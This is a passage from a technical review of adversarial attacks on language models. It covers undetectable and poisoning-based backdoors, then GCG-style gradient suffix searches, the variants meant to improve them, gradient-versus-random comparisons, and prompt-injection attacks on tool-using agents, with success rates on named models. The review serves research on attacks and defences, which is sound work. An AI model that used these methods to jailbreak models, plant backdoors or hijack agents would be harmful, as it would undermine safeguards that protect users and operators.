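Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with all the weights. Any such input would contain a valid signature, so an efficient method for finding one would also be an efficient way to forge signatures. This applies to gradient search too, because computing a gradient takes only modestly longer than running the network. If forgery is infeasible, the gradient cannot contain usable information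 about where the triggers are.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, but this is about the weakest assumption that modern cryptography can be based on. Digital signatures can be built from any one-way function, so breaking one signature scheme would not invalidate the theorem.

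An inspector might recognise the signature checker in the weights, as the puzzle's solver recognised MD5, and still be unable to find an input that activates the backdoor. A second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues hides the backdoor's existence even from someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. This works for networks with one hidden layer and needs more specific assumptions: that certain lattice problems are hard, for one type of network, and that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard, for another. An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would defeat the first version but would not affect the general signature theorem.

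These constructions concern classifiers, and the hidden ones take continuous inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends hidden backdoors to language models using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals little about how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as far from practical and notes that even the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated circuits. A 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues is closer to the search problem. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they compile cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that a defender cannot find an input that sets it off even with full access to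 the weights.

### Whether ordinary training can build such a lock

Kaneko proves that poisoning alone cannot create a backdoor with this kind of protection. The theorem covers attackers who influence training only by labelling which example inputs should set off the behaviour. If training on those examples installs the attacker's rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. These attackers therefore cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples.

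Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models learned it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, a problem related to those in lattice cryptography. Both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had fitted 82% to 87% of their training examples, so fine-tuning had made them memorise examples without learning the rule.

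The theorem is less help to a defender who has no examples of the trigger. A string of twenty random tokens is easy to learn from examples, but without one it could be almost impossible to find if the model responded only to the whole string. Kaneko says that finding a single trigger is a separate problem. In practice, trained models often respond to parts of a trigger, which can guide a search. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model not to respond to those parts.

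Another of Kaneko's experiments comes close to testing this. The backdoor fired only if several strings were all present, and training on prompts with some of the strings missing taught the model to ignore partial matches. The defender generated inputs with PICCOLO, a 2022 method that searches for triggers by optimising over the model, and then learned the rule from the model's responses. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having correctly labelled examples. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within the limit of 10,000 examples, although the attacker had installed the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning.

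## How a gradient ranks token replacements, and where the ranking goes wrong

In an ordinary language model, unlike in the password network, the gradient is almost never zero, and a search can use it to score every possible token replacement at once. But the scores are estimates and can be badly wrong.

### The linear estimate

Suppose the token at some position of the suffix has the embedding u, and the search considers replacing it with a token whose embedding is v. Let g be the gradient of the loss at u, a list of numbers that give the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the embedding changes. The replacement then changes the loss by approximately

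(v − u) · g,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If u = (1, 0), v = (3, 1) and g = (−0.5, 0.2), then v − u = (2, 1) and the predicted change is −1.0 + 0.2 = −0.8. This linear estimate would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the embedding.

The estimate takes little compute. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass from the loss to the input give the gradient at every position. A matrix multiplication then scores the whole vocabulary. At each position, u · g is the same for all candidates, so a search can rank them by v · g alone.

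Many papers describe the same calculation with one-hot vectors, which have an entry of 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to show that the derivative with respect to a token's entry is v · g, so both descriptions give the same ranking.

### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (2017) uses the estimate to fool text classifiers that read one character at a time. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate which single character change would raise the classifier's loss most, as *White-to-Black* (2019) explains. To change several characters, HotFlip keeps the few most promising sequences of changes at each step and extends them.

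*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the idea to prompts. It searches for a few tokens that, when added to every input, make a language model more likely to give the right label. It uses the estimate only to pick the k best-scoring tokens for one position, then computes the exact objective for each. ARCA and GCG kept this check.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which searches for a prompt and its output together, such as a harmless prompt that leads to a toxic reply. Changing an output token affects how likely that token is after the preceding text and how likely the later tokens are. The gradient misses the first effect, but a single forward pass gives it exactly for every token in the vocabulary, so ARCA uses the gradient to estimate only the second. ARCA also averages the gradients at several randomly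 chosen tokens, whereas AutoPrompt uses the gradient at the current token. Jones and colleagues reason that a linear estimate gets worse with distance, so an average over many points may describe the whole space better, and they found that averaging worked better in practice. Of these two changes, only the averaging matters when the target text is fixed, as in a suffix search.

AutoPrompt picks one token position in advance and ARCA works through the positions in turn, but GCG considers replacements at every position in each step. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried to make Vicuna produce 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG produced 88 of them, AutoPrompt produced 25, and the continuous methods PEZ and GBDA produced none. GCG and AutoPrompt use the same estimate and tested the same number of candidates per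 step, so GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt comes from spreading the tests over all positions.

### One step of GCG and its cost

With a 20-token suffix, a GCG step first computes the gradient at all 20 positions. For each position, the search shortlists the 256 tokens with the best scores, for a total of 5,120 possible replacements. It draws 512 of these uniformly at random and runs the model on each altered suffix to get the exact loss. The suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step. The pseudocode does not compare this new suffix with the old one, so the loss can rise.

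A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single replacements. Each step tests 0.08% of them. Testing them all would take 1,250 times as much computation per step. A typical run of 500 steps makes 256,000 tests, less than half the number needed for one exhaustive step.

Those tests account for nearly all the computation, since the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass per step. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, measured 9.2 seconds and about 2 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per step for Llama-2-7B on an A100 GPU. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, reported a similar 8.9 seconds. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 500 steps take about 77 minutes and 10¹⁷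 operations, the budget that *Claudini* set for each attack.

Random sampling from a shortlist lets GCG tolerate a poor ranking. A step has only about a 10% chance of testing the best replacement on the shortlist, but a 99% chance of testing at least one of the best 1%. The gradient only has to put some good replacements on the shortlist, because GCG then computes the exact loss of each one it tests and picks the best.

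### A failure worked by hand

Suppose that each embedding is a single number e, the loss is (e − 1)², and the current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1. The slope there is −2, so the estimate predicts that moving to e will change the loss by −2e. Take three candidate tokens:

| Candidate | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| e = 1 | −2 | −1 |
| e = 4 | −8 | +8 |

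The token at 4 ranks first, although it is the only one that makes the loss worse. The gap between the true and the predicted change is e² in this example, so a token eight times as far away has an error 64 times as large.

A search that swapped in the top-ranked token without testing it would raise the loss from 1 to 9. Testing all three would show that the token at 1 is best. ARCA's averaging also helps. The slopes at the four tokens are −2, −1, 0 and 6, which average 0.75. A positive slope ranks smaller values of e higher, so the token at 4 drops to last place. But the token at 0.5 now ranks first, ahead of the better one at 1.

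### Distance as the general cause

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the estimate fails for the same reason. It approximates the loss near the current token, and the other tokens are not near. Xu and colleagues use a standard bound for smooth functions. Under this bound, the loss after a replacement can exceed the estimate by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between the two tokens' embeddings and with how sharply the loss curves.

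*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2024) proves that GCG's top-ranked token is the best choice for the linearised loss, which is what the loss would be if the gradient estimate were exact. GCG therefore uses the estimate correctly. To rank tokens better, a search needs information that the linear estimate leaves out, such as how far away each token is.

Wang and colleagues point out that the standard gradient attacks on image classifiers are optimal in the same sense. The linear estimate works well for images because the attacker may change the image only slightly, and the estimate is accurate over such short distances. An image attacker can also take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In the worked example, ten steps of 0.1 would lead from 0 to the minimum at 1. A token search can't take small steps because it has to jump from one token to another.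 Wang and colleagues conclude that token gradients are only marginally better than choosing tokens at random.

A harmless use of the estimate offers some evidence that distance is the problem. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for glitch tokens, which a model cannot reliably repeat when asked to. It estimates how uncertain the model would be for each of the 32 tokens nearest to the current one, then computes the exact uncertainty for the eight most promising and moves to the best of these. The search generally found fewer glitch tokens when it used larger neighbourhoods, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the estimate's loss of accuracy. Another possible explanation is that glitch tokens tend to cluster together, as Wu and colleagues mention when describing an earlier detection method, so a search that stays close to one may find others even if its estimates are no more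 accurate.

### Measured agreement between predicted and true loss

*Faster-GCG* compares the ranking by gradient with the ranking by exact loss. During a 100-step search with a one-token suffix, it ranked the 64 shortlisted tokens both ways at every tenth step. The agreement between the rankings was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

This figure comes from ten rankings, apparently all from the same run, and it covers only tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted. The gradient could be useless for ordering the 64 shortlisted tokens and still be useful for picking them out of tens of thousands. Still, the near-random order within the shortlist explains why GCG has to test so many candidates.

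In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested where in the model the linear estimate holds. They randomly changed tokens in adversarial suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat and recorded the resulting hidden states and losses. For each layer, they compared the true loss with a linear score computed from that layer's gradient. The correlation was above 0.8 after the 14th of the model's 32 layers. So the estimate seems to lose most of its accuracy in the first half of the network, which an attacker cannot avoid because tokens enter at the first layer.

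The same experiment compared positions at the middle layer. The linear score correlated only very weakly with the loss at the suffix's own positions, but strongly at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. Presumably most of the suffix's influence has moved to that last position by the middle layer.

### Attempts to repair the ranking

Each of five repairs to GCG raised its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, according to the researchers who designed them:

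| Repair | Source | GCG | With repair | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise distant tokens | *Faster-GCG* | 58% | 66% | None per step |
| Rank by direction before step size | Xu and colleagues | 55% | 65% | 10% fewer steps |
| Scale down part of the gradient | Li, Guo and colleagues | 38% | 62% | None per step |
| Choose positions by gradient | Li, Hao and colleagues | 54% | 74% | 35% fewer steps |
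| Screen candidates with a small model | Zhao and colleagues | 69% | 81% | Steps 3.5 times as fast |

GCG's own success rate ranges from 38% to 69% across these experiments because they use different requests, judges and numbers of tests per step. The gains in different rows are therefore not comparable.

Faster-GCG penalises each token in proportion to its distance from the current token. This raised the agreement between predicted and true rankings from 0.044 to 0.285. In the worked example, the bad token at 4 still ranks first if the penalty's weight is below 2, but above 2 the whole order reverses and the nearest token ranks ahead of the best one. On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 59% with no penalty to 60% with a weight of 3 and 66% with a weight of 10, then fell back to 59% with a weight of 30.

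The 66% success rate also depends on two other changes. Faster-GCG samples higher-ranked tokens more often, and it never tests the same suffix twice, whereas about 6% of GCG's tests are repeats. Sampling higher-ranked tokens more often gained almost nothing without the distance penalty, as one would expect if GCG's original ranking is close to random. With the penalty but without the ban on repeats, the success rate fell to 42%, below GCG's 58%, probably because the search kept returning to the same few suffixes.

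These results come from runs with 64 tests per step. With 64 tests, Faster-GCG succeeded about as often as GCG did with 512 (66.0% against 65.5%) and took 7 minutes instead of 49. When both methods used 512 tests, Faster-GCG's lead shrank to less than two points, so a better ranking mostly reduces the number of tests the search needs. The advantage was also smaller on other models. Averaged over five, the success rate with 64 tests rose from 65.8% to 69.5%.

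The estimated drop in loss is the product of the gradient's size, the distance to the new token, and how well the move lines up with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A distant token can therefore score well even if it lies in a rather poor direction. TAO-Attack first keeps the tokens with the best direction, then favours those with a large predicted drop. This makes sense because, of two tokens with the same predicted drop, the one in the better direction is closer, so its estimate is more reliable. Filtering by direction has no effect when all the candidates lie in the same direction, as in the worked example.

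The evidence for this rule on its own is thin. All the success rates in those experiments are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test used as few as 20 requests. If so, the ten-point gain is two requests. Changing the loss as well had a much larger effect, raising the success rate from 65% to 100%. The Faster-GCG paper tested the full TAO-Attack, including its loss, with 64 candidates per step. TAO-Attack beat GCG on Llama 2 (69% against 58%) but did worse on Llama 3.1 (57% against 65%).

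**Scaled gradients.** Each block of a transformer computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. The gradient therefore flows back along two paths, one through the correction and one that skips it. Li, Guo and colleagues found that the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks, and that the skip path affected the loss much more. Their method, LSGM, halves the contribution from the correction in every block. When they reduced the skip path's contribution instead, the success rate fell to zero.

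The modified gradient must be less accurate than the true gradient for very small changes in the embedding, but it is evidently more accurate for the jumps between tokens that a search makes. Li, Guo and colleagues combined LSGM with a second change, which replaces the gradient at one hidden state with the direction in which the attack has moved that state so far. The combination reached a success rate of 68% with 20 tests per step, in about 3 minutes per suffix. GCG with its usual 512 tests per step took 85 minutes and reached 44%. This is the best evidence that a more accurate ranking can greatly reduce the number of tests a search needs.

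**Index gradients.** GCG gives every position in the suffix an equal chance of being changed. Li, Hao and colleagues noticed that the winning replacements usually came at positions where the current token's score, u · g, was positive, so their method, MAGIC, changes only those positions. This might help because the linear estimate of the change is v · g − u · g, so a large positive u · g means a larger predicted drop for any replacement. GCG can ignore u · g when it compares tokens within one position, where it is the same for every replacement, but the term matters when comparing positions. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary cut-off, however, since the best position also depends on which replacements are available there.

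MAGIC also replaces several tokens at once (for example, four when 16 positions qualify), so the gain from 54% to 74% may come as much from that as from the choice of positions. The same modifications raised the success rate of a version of GCG with momentum from 56% to 70%. The success rate of GCG with probe sampling stayed at 60%, but the search needed about 9% fewer steps.

**Probe sampling.** Zhao and colleagues leave the gradient step unchanged and use less computation to test the candidates. GPT-2 computes the loss for all 512 candidates, and the target model computes it for a random 32. The more closely the two models' rankings of those 32 agree, the fewer of GPT-2's lowest-loss candidates the target model then tests. At the average agreement of 0.45, the target model tests about 35 more, for a total of about 67 instead of 512.

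An agreement of 0.45 is hard to interpret because the paper's formula and pseudocode imply different scales. By the formula, two unrelated rankings would score 0.5, so GPT-2's ranking would be no help. The pseudocode uses the standard rank correlation, on which unrelated rankings score 0 and 0.45 is moderate agreement. Small models whose rankings agreed more closely with Llama 2's did not have higher success rates. Flan-T5 had the highest agreement (0.61) and the lowest success rate (57%), while Sheared-LLaMA had the lowest agreement (0.35) and the highest success rate (91%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that screening raises the success rate by adding randomness to a greedy search.

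The Faster-GCG paper reproduced probe sampling's gain in speed but not its gain in success. In its test on Llama 2, with 512 candidates per step, probe sampling cut the time from 49 minutes to 12, but the success rate fell from 65.5% to 56.8%. Plain GCG with 64 candidates took 7 minutes and reached 58.2%, so testing fewer candidates was faster than screening 512 with GPT-2 and worked at least as well.

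## Gradient guidance compared with random replacement

The simplest way to measure what the gradient contributes to a search like GCG is to fill the shortlist with random tokens instead of using the gradient to choose them. The starting suffix, the number of steps, the number of candidates per step and the rule of keeping the candidate with the lowest exact loss all stay the same. Any systematic difference in the outcome then comes from how the shortlist was chosen.

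Gradient guidance may improve only slightly on random replacement, because exact testing makes up for poor proposals, especially when each step tests many candidates. Suppose that random replacements change the loss by amounts that follow a bell curve, and that each gradient-chosen candidate is as good as the best of ten random ones. With 8 candidates per step, the best random one is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical replacement, and the best guided one is 2.4 better. With 512 candidates, these figures rise to 3.0 and 3.7, so the advantage of guidance shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.6. Even the smaller advantage could add up over hundreds of steps, so only experiments can show how much it matters.

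### The same search with random proposals

Pandya and colleagues ran this comparison on 50 prompt-injection cases, in the setting SecAlign's designers used. In each case, the model receives an instruction and a document. The document ends with an injected order to print one fixed word, followed by a 20-token suffix that the search can change. Both versions of the search took 500 steps, tested 512 candidates per step and started from the same random suffix. The guided version drew candidates from GCG's usual gradient-based shortlist, and the unguided version drew them from 256 random tokens at each position.

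The difference for each case is the lowest loss the guided search reached minus the lowest loss the unguided search reached, so a negative number favours the gradient. With one start per case, the difference averaged 0.7, slightly in favour of random proposals. Averaging over more starts, up to five per case, moved the mean to −0.1 and then to −0.2.

The individual differences were much larger than these means, with a standard deviation of 8.4 for one start. Because the loss is a negative log-probability, a difference of 8.4 means one search made the target about 4,400 times as likely as the other. The unguided search did better about as often as the guided one. Averaging over more starts reduced the standard deviation to 3.5 and then 2.5. Luck therefore mattered far more than the gradient, and anyone who compares two methods using one run per case can easily mistake a lucky run for a better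 method.

The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit from using the gradient. With 50 cases and a standard deviation of 2.5, a mean of −0.2 has a 95% range of roughly −0.9 to 0.5. At −0.9, the gradient would typically make the target about two and a half times as likely. The test also used only one target word and compared losses, not success rates. Pandya and colleagues consider the gradients of the token-forcing loss a poor guide, so they built an attack on the model's attention instead.

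### Success rates with and without the gradient

Three other groups compared success rates. Wang and colleagues ran GCG and a random counterpart on 200 harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) compared GCG with a gradient-free local search on Llama 2, allowing each method a 20-token suffix and 250,000 loss evaluations. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. They hid an order in the data that the agent reads and counted a success if the agent carried it out. Their searches ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step and could change 15 tokens on either side of the order.

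| Model | Source | GCG | Random proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wang and colleagues | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Wang and colleagues | 44.5% | 33.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | Wang and colleagues | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Nurlanov and colleagues | 45% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | Hofer and colleagues | about 25% | about 33% |

The figures from Wang and colleagues are for 500 steps. Both searches succeeded almost every time on Mistral and Vicuna, so the results on those models could not show a difference between the searches.

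On Qwen3-4B, random proposals did better than gradient-guided ones. They also produced at least one success in four runs for about 67% of the task combinations, compared with 50% for the gradient. But the test covered at most 40 combinations, so the gap is no more than about seven. This result is reasonable evidence that the gradient gave no large benefit there, but weak evidence that it did harm.

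The two results for Llama 2 are harder to reconcile. A 25-point gap on 200 requests is far too large to be chance, but Nurlanov and colleagues found a gap of 3 points, within their margin of error. One likely cause is the choice of positions. Wang and colleagues' random search fixes one position and tries random tokens there, while GCG spreads its candidates over the whole suffix. The same difference gave GCG its large lead over AutoPrompt, although both used gradients. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from how the search chooses positions rather than from the gradient. The two experiments also used different requests and judges.

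Wang and colleagues also compared running times. A GCG step took 85% longer than a random one, so 500 GCG steps took about as long as 900 random steps. After 1,000 steps, the random search had succeeded on 47.0% of the requests on Llama 3, slightly more than GCG had after 500. On Llama 2, it had succeeded on only 37.5%, still far fewer than GCG had after 500.

To test the gradient's ranking directly, the same researchers tried every token in the vocabulary at four suffix positions for each of 20 requests, then compared the true order of the losses with the order the gradient predicted. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, based on how much the tops of the two lists overlapped at different depths. Gradient rankings scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models, and random rankings scored about 0.50. The researchers report that the figure is typically above 0.90 for image models.

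The conclusion that gradients are only marginally better than random choice may be too strong for GCG, which uses only the top of the ranking. Two unrelated rankings share about half the entries in their top halves but only about 1% of those in their top hundredths, so random rankings can score 0.5 only if the measure gives about equal weight to every depth of the list. GCG's shortlist of 256 tokens is less than 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary, so even a good shortlist would barely raise the score. Llama 2 scored 0.506. By a rough calculation, if all the agreement beyond chance were at the top of the list, about 50 of the gradient's best 256 tokens would be among the true best 256, compared with two by chance. The same score could equally come from slight agreement spread over the whole list.

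### Fourteen methods on the same budget

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They ran each method on 15 harmful requests per model, with three random starts per request, for a total of 180 cases. Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one standard GCG run uses on these models. In each case, they ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss reached, then averaged each method's ranks.

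| Method | Source of proposals | Tests per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with momentum | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random | 32 | about 5 |

PAL and MAC are variants of GCG. MAC uses momentum, which blends each gradient with those from earlier steps. RAL is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient.

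Two methods differ significantly, at the 5% level, if their mean ranks are more than 1.48 apart. PAL is significantly better than both GCG and RAL. The gaps between GCG and RAL (half a rank), PAL and MAC, and MAC and GCG are not significant. MAC and RAL are about 1.5 apart, which is too close to the threshold to judge from rounded figures.

PAL's lead over RAL is the best evidence in this benchmark that the gradient helps, but the two methods also differ in another way. RAL tests a quarter as many candidates per step, so it takes about four times as many steps on the same budget, and nobody knows whether that helps or hurts it. PAL's lead over GCG can't come from having a gradient, since both have one. That lead is about three times the gap between GCG and RAL, so settings such as the number of candidates tested per step may matter as much as whether the candidates come from the gradient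 or from random replacement.

HotFlip, which relies on the gradient's estimate without exact tests, performed significantly worse than every other method, including all the gradient-free ones. A search with exact tests but no gradient, however, nearly matched GCG.

The ranking held up well in other conditions. It largely matched a ranking by how harmful the replies were (a correlation of 0.90), and PAL also came first at three smaller budgets. A second benchmark used embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so that a search engine can compare them. Each method tried to make a planted passage rank highly for chosen queries. PAL, MAC and GCG, which all use gradients, again took the top three places, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. However, ranks don't measure how much better one method is than another, so a method that wins consistently may do so by a tiny margin.

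### Predicted gradients

If GCG needs only a rough guide, an approximate gradient should work as well as the real one. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* by training a linear formula to predict the gradient from a hidden state partway through the model, which avoids the backward pass. The rest of GCG stayed the same, including the exact test of every candidate.

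On 320 harmful requests, GCG succeeded 49.4% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. On Llama-2-7B the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%, and on Qwen3-4B they were 5.0% and 4.4%. None of these differences is significant. GCG produced suffixes 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predicted gradients.

This result could mean that the predicted gradients are accurate or that GCG does not need accurate gradients. Another experiment by Ciosek and colleagues favours the second explanation. They attacked the models by changing the embeddings directly, with no exact tests to correct a bad step, and predicted gradients usually did much worse than exact ones. With ten steps, the success rate fell from 72.1% with exact gradients to 18.7% with predicted ones on Qwen2.5-3B, and from 49.3% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B. The comparison is only suggestive because the predictors for the two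 kinds of attack had different training data and objectives.

The missing control is GCG with random proposals. Ciosek and colleagues did include a random baseline, which succeeded on 5.9% of the requests on Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% on Llama-2-7B. But it draws one random suffix per request and uses it without testing or improving it, so, as they note, it is not a version of GCG with random candidates. Comparing GCG with this baseline shows that searching works better than using a single random suffix, but leaves open whether gradient guidance works better than random proposals.

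### When a gradient is worth its cost

Computing a gradient takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary tests, which adds less than 1% to a step with 512 tests and up to 9% to a step with 32. Wang and colleagues measured steps that were 85% longer, and Ciosek and colleagues gained a speed-up by skipping the backward pass. Both differences are far larger than the added computation, and small numbers of tests, memory limits or inefficient code could explain them. Random proposals may therefore catch up with gradient guidance, as they did on Llama 3, when the methods are compared by running time instead of operation count.

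The experiments are consistent with gradient guidance giving a small average benefit that depends on the conditions. The benefit disappears on models where any search succeeds, and running hundreds of exact tests per step can hide most of it. It should be larger when each step tests few candidates, although no experiment here varied the number of tests both with and without the gradient. The results conflict mainly on Llama 2, and rerunning Wang and colleagues' comparison with random proposals at all positions would help considerably to resolve the conflict.

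The gradient takes little extra compute, so an attacker with the model's weights has little reason not to use it. Without the weights, an attacker loses less than one might expect and can choose more freely which models to attack together. Gradient methods that attack several models at once usually need models with the same vocabulary, but Nurlanov and colleagues' method only compares losses, so it can optimise one suffix against models with different vocabularies.

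Good proposals can still make a large difference. Hofer and colleagues also tried TAP, an attack in which one language model writes an injection and revises it based on the target's response. With GPT-5 writing the injections, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 23.0% for GCG on the same 80 task combinations. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proposals, because TAP can write whole passages of ordinary text while GCG changes 30 tokens.

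### What the search itself contributes

Search can improve an attack considerably even when random proposals work as well as gradient-guided ones. On Qwen2.5-3B, GCG succeeded more than eight times as often as Ciosek and colleagues' unsearched suffixes. In Hofer and colleagues' agent tests, the injected instruction with no added tokens succeeded about 25% of the time in one of the two environments used for the gradient comparison and almost never in the other. Its average was roughly 12%, compared with 25% for GCG and 33% for the random version. In both studies, most of the improvement over the baseline came from testing candidates and keeping the best.

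An attack's success can also come from parts unrelated to its proposals. On Llama 2, Nurlanov and colleagues' core search reached 42%, compared with 45% for GCG, while their full method reached 80%. Most of that rise came from the last stage, which picks 100 varied, low-loss suffixes from those already tested and uses a classifier to find the ones that actually produce harmful replies. GCG was run without this stage, so the 80% is not evidence that gradient-free search is better.

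Handwritten text also makes the two methods harder to compare. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) placed each request in a long handwritten template of instructions and added a 25-token suffix. Their random search changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random place and keeps the change if it makes the first word of a compliant reply more likely. It needs no gradient, so it also works on commercial models that reveal their output token probabilities. It ran for up to 10,000 iterations per start, about 4% of the number of tests in a typical GCG run.

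On 50 harmful requests, the template alone never worked on Llama-3-8B, and adding random search raised the success rate to 100%. The rate rose from 0% to 50% on Llama-2-7B and from 20% to 84% on Gemma-7B. Starting the search from suffixes that had worked on easier requests brought both to 100%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone worked for every request, so search could not improve the rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not report results for the search without the template on the Llama models, so the 100% on Llama-3-8B shows that the search was necessary there, but not that it would have been enough by itself.

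Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the same template on Gemma-3-12B with 100 requests that the search had not used. A suffix of twenty exclamation marks scored 2% without the template and 72% with it. Replacing the exclamation marks with an optimised suffix added at most about 6 points when the search used one request at a time. When it used ten requests at once, two of the optimised versions did worse than the template with exclamation marks. The template therefore accounts for most of the success on Gemma-3-12B, whereas on Llama-3-8B it achieved nothing until the search supplied a suffix.

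## Searching in continuous space and rounding back to tokens

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues got Vicuna to produce toxic text at most 8% of the time by inserting tokens. When they instead altered the pixels of an image given to Mini GPT-4, which is Vicuna with an image encoder attached, the model produced the chosen toxic text every time. The same method also worked every time on LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, two other models that accept images. Each image attack started from random pixels and took at most 500 gradient steps.

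An image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which enter the language model where token embeddings would otherwise go. These vectors don't have to match any token, so the search can take small steps that a token search cannot. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since an image and a 30-token insertion give the attacker different amounts of freedom, but a gap between 8% and 100% on the same language model is hard to explain without this difference in step size.

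An attacker who has the model's weights can leave out the image and optimise the embedding vectors directly. Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per embedding, so a 20-token suffix becomes 81,920 numbers, each of which can change by any amount. In experiments by Ciosek and colleagues, ten steps of this optimisation broke Qwen2.5-3B more often than a full GCG run did.

Success with free vectors does not prove that a successful token sequence exists. Token sequences are isolated points in continuous space, and the loss can be low between them and high at every one. But if no vectors worked, no tokens would either, because every token sequence is also a sequence of vectors, so the lowest loss over all vectors can never be above the lowest loss over tokens.

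### The discretisation gap

A continuous relaxation replaces the choice of a token with a variable that can change smoothly, such as a free vector or a mixture of token embeddings with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. After the search, the attacker rounds the result to real tokens, usually by taking the nearest embedding or the token with the largest weight. The discretisation gap is the rise in loss from this rounding.

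Suppose that each embedding is a single number e, the loss is 4e², and the vocabulary has three tokens:

| Input | e | Loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| A | −1 | 4 | 2% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 37% |

An even mixture of A and B has a loss of 0, but rounding it to either A or B raises the loss to 4. Rounding to the nearest embedding gives C, with a loss of 1. No rounding rule can do better, because C has the lowest loss of any real token. Of the loss of 4, then, 1 is unavoidable with this vocabulary and the other 3 come from rounding to the wrong token.

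In the bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested rounding on the harmless task of finding a 20-token suffix that makes a model answer in German. The search tried to match the hidden states produced by adding a fixed "answer in German" vector inside the model. Free vectors worked for 97% of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Qwen3-1.7B, but none of the suffixes produced German after Akar replaced each vector with the nearest token. A version of GCG with the same objective succeeded on 53% of the prompts for Gemma and 80% for Qwen, so working token sequences existed for most of the prompts even though rounding found none.

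The token search's remaining shortfall also varied. When the fixed vector was twice as strong, the token search reached 87% on Gemma and 97% on Qwen. Free vectors fell to 93% on Gemma and to 70% on Qwen, because Qwen often gave empty replies. Matching the hidden states more closely did not always produce the behaviour.

### GBDA and PEZ

GBDA reduces the gap by making the mixture resemble a random choice of one token. For every position, it keeps a score θᵥ for each token v, adds random noise gᵥ and calculates the weights

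wᵥ = exp((θᵥ + gᵥ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The noise is −log(−log r), with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this choice, known as Gumbel noise, the token with the highest noisy score is a random draw in which each token's probability is proportional to exp(θᵥ). The temperature T controls how concentrated the weights are. At a high temperature many tokens share the weight, and at a low one nearly all of it falls on a single token. The formula is smooth, so gradient descent can adjust the scores.

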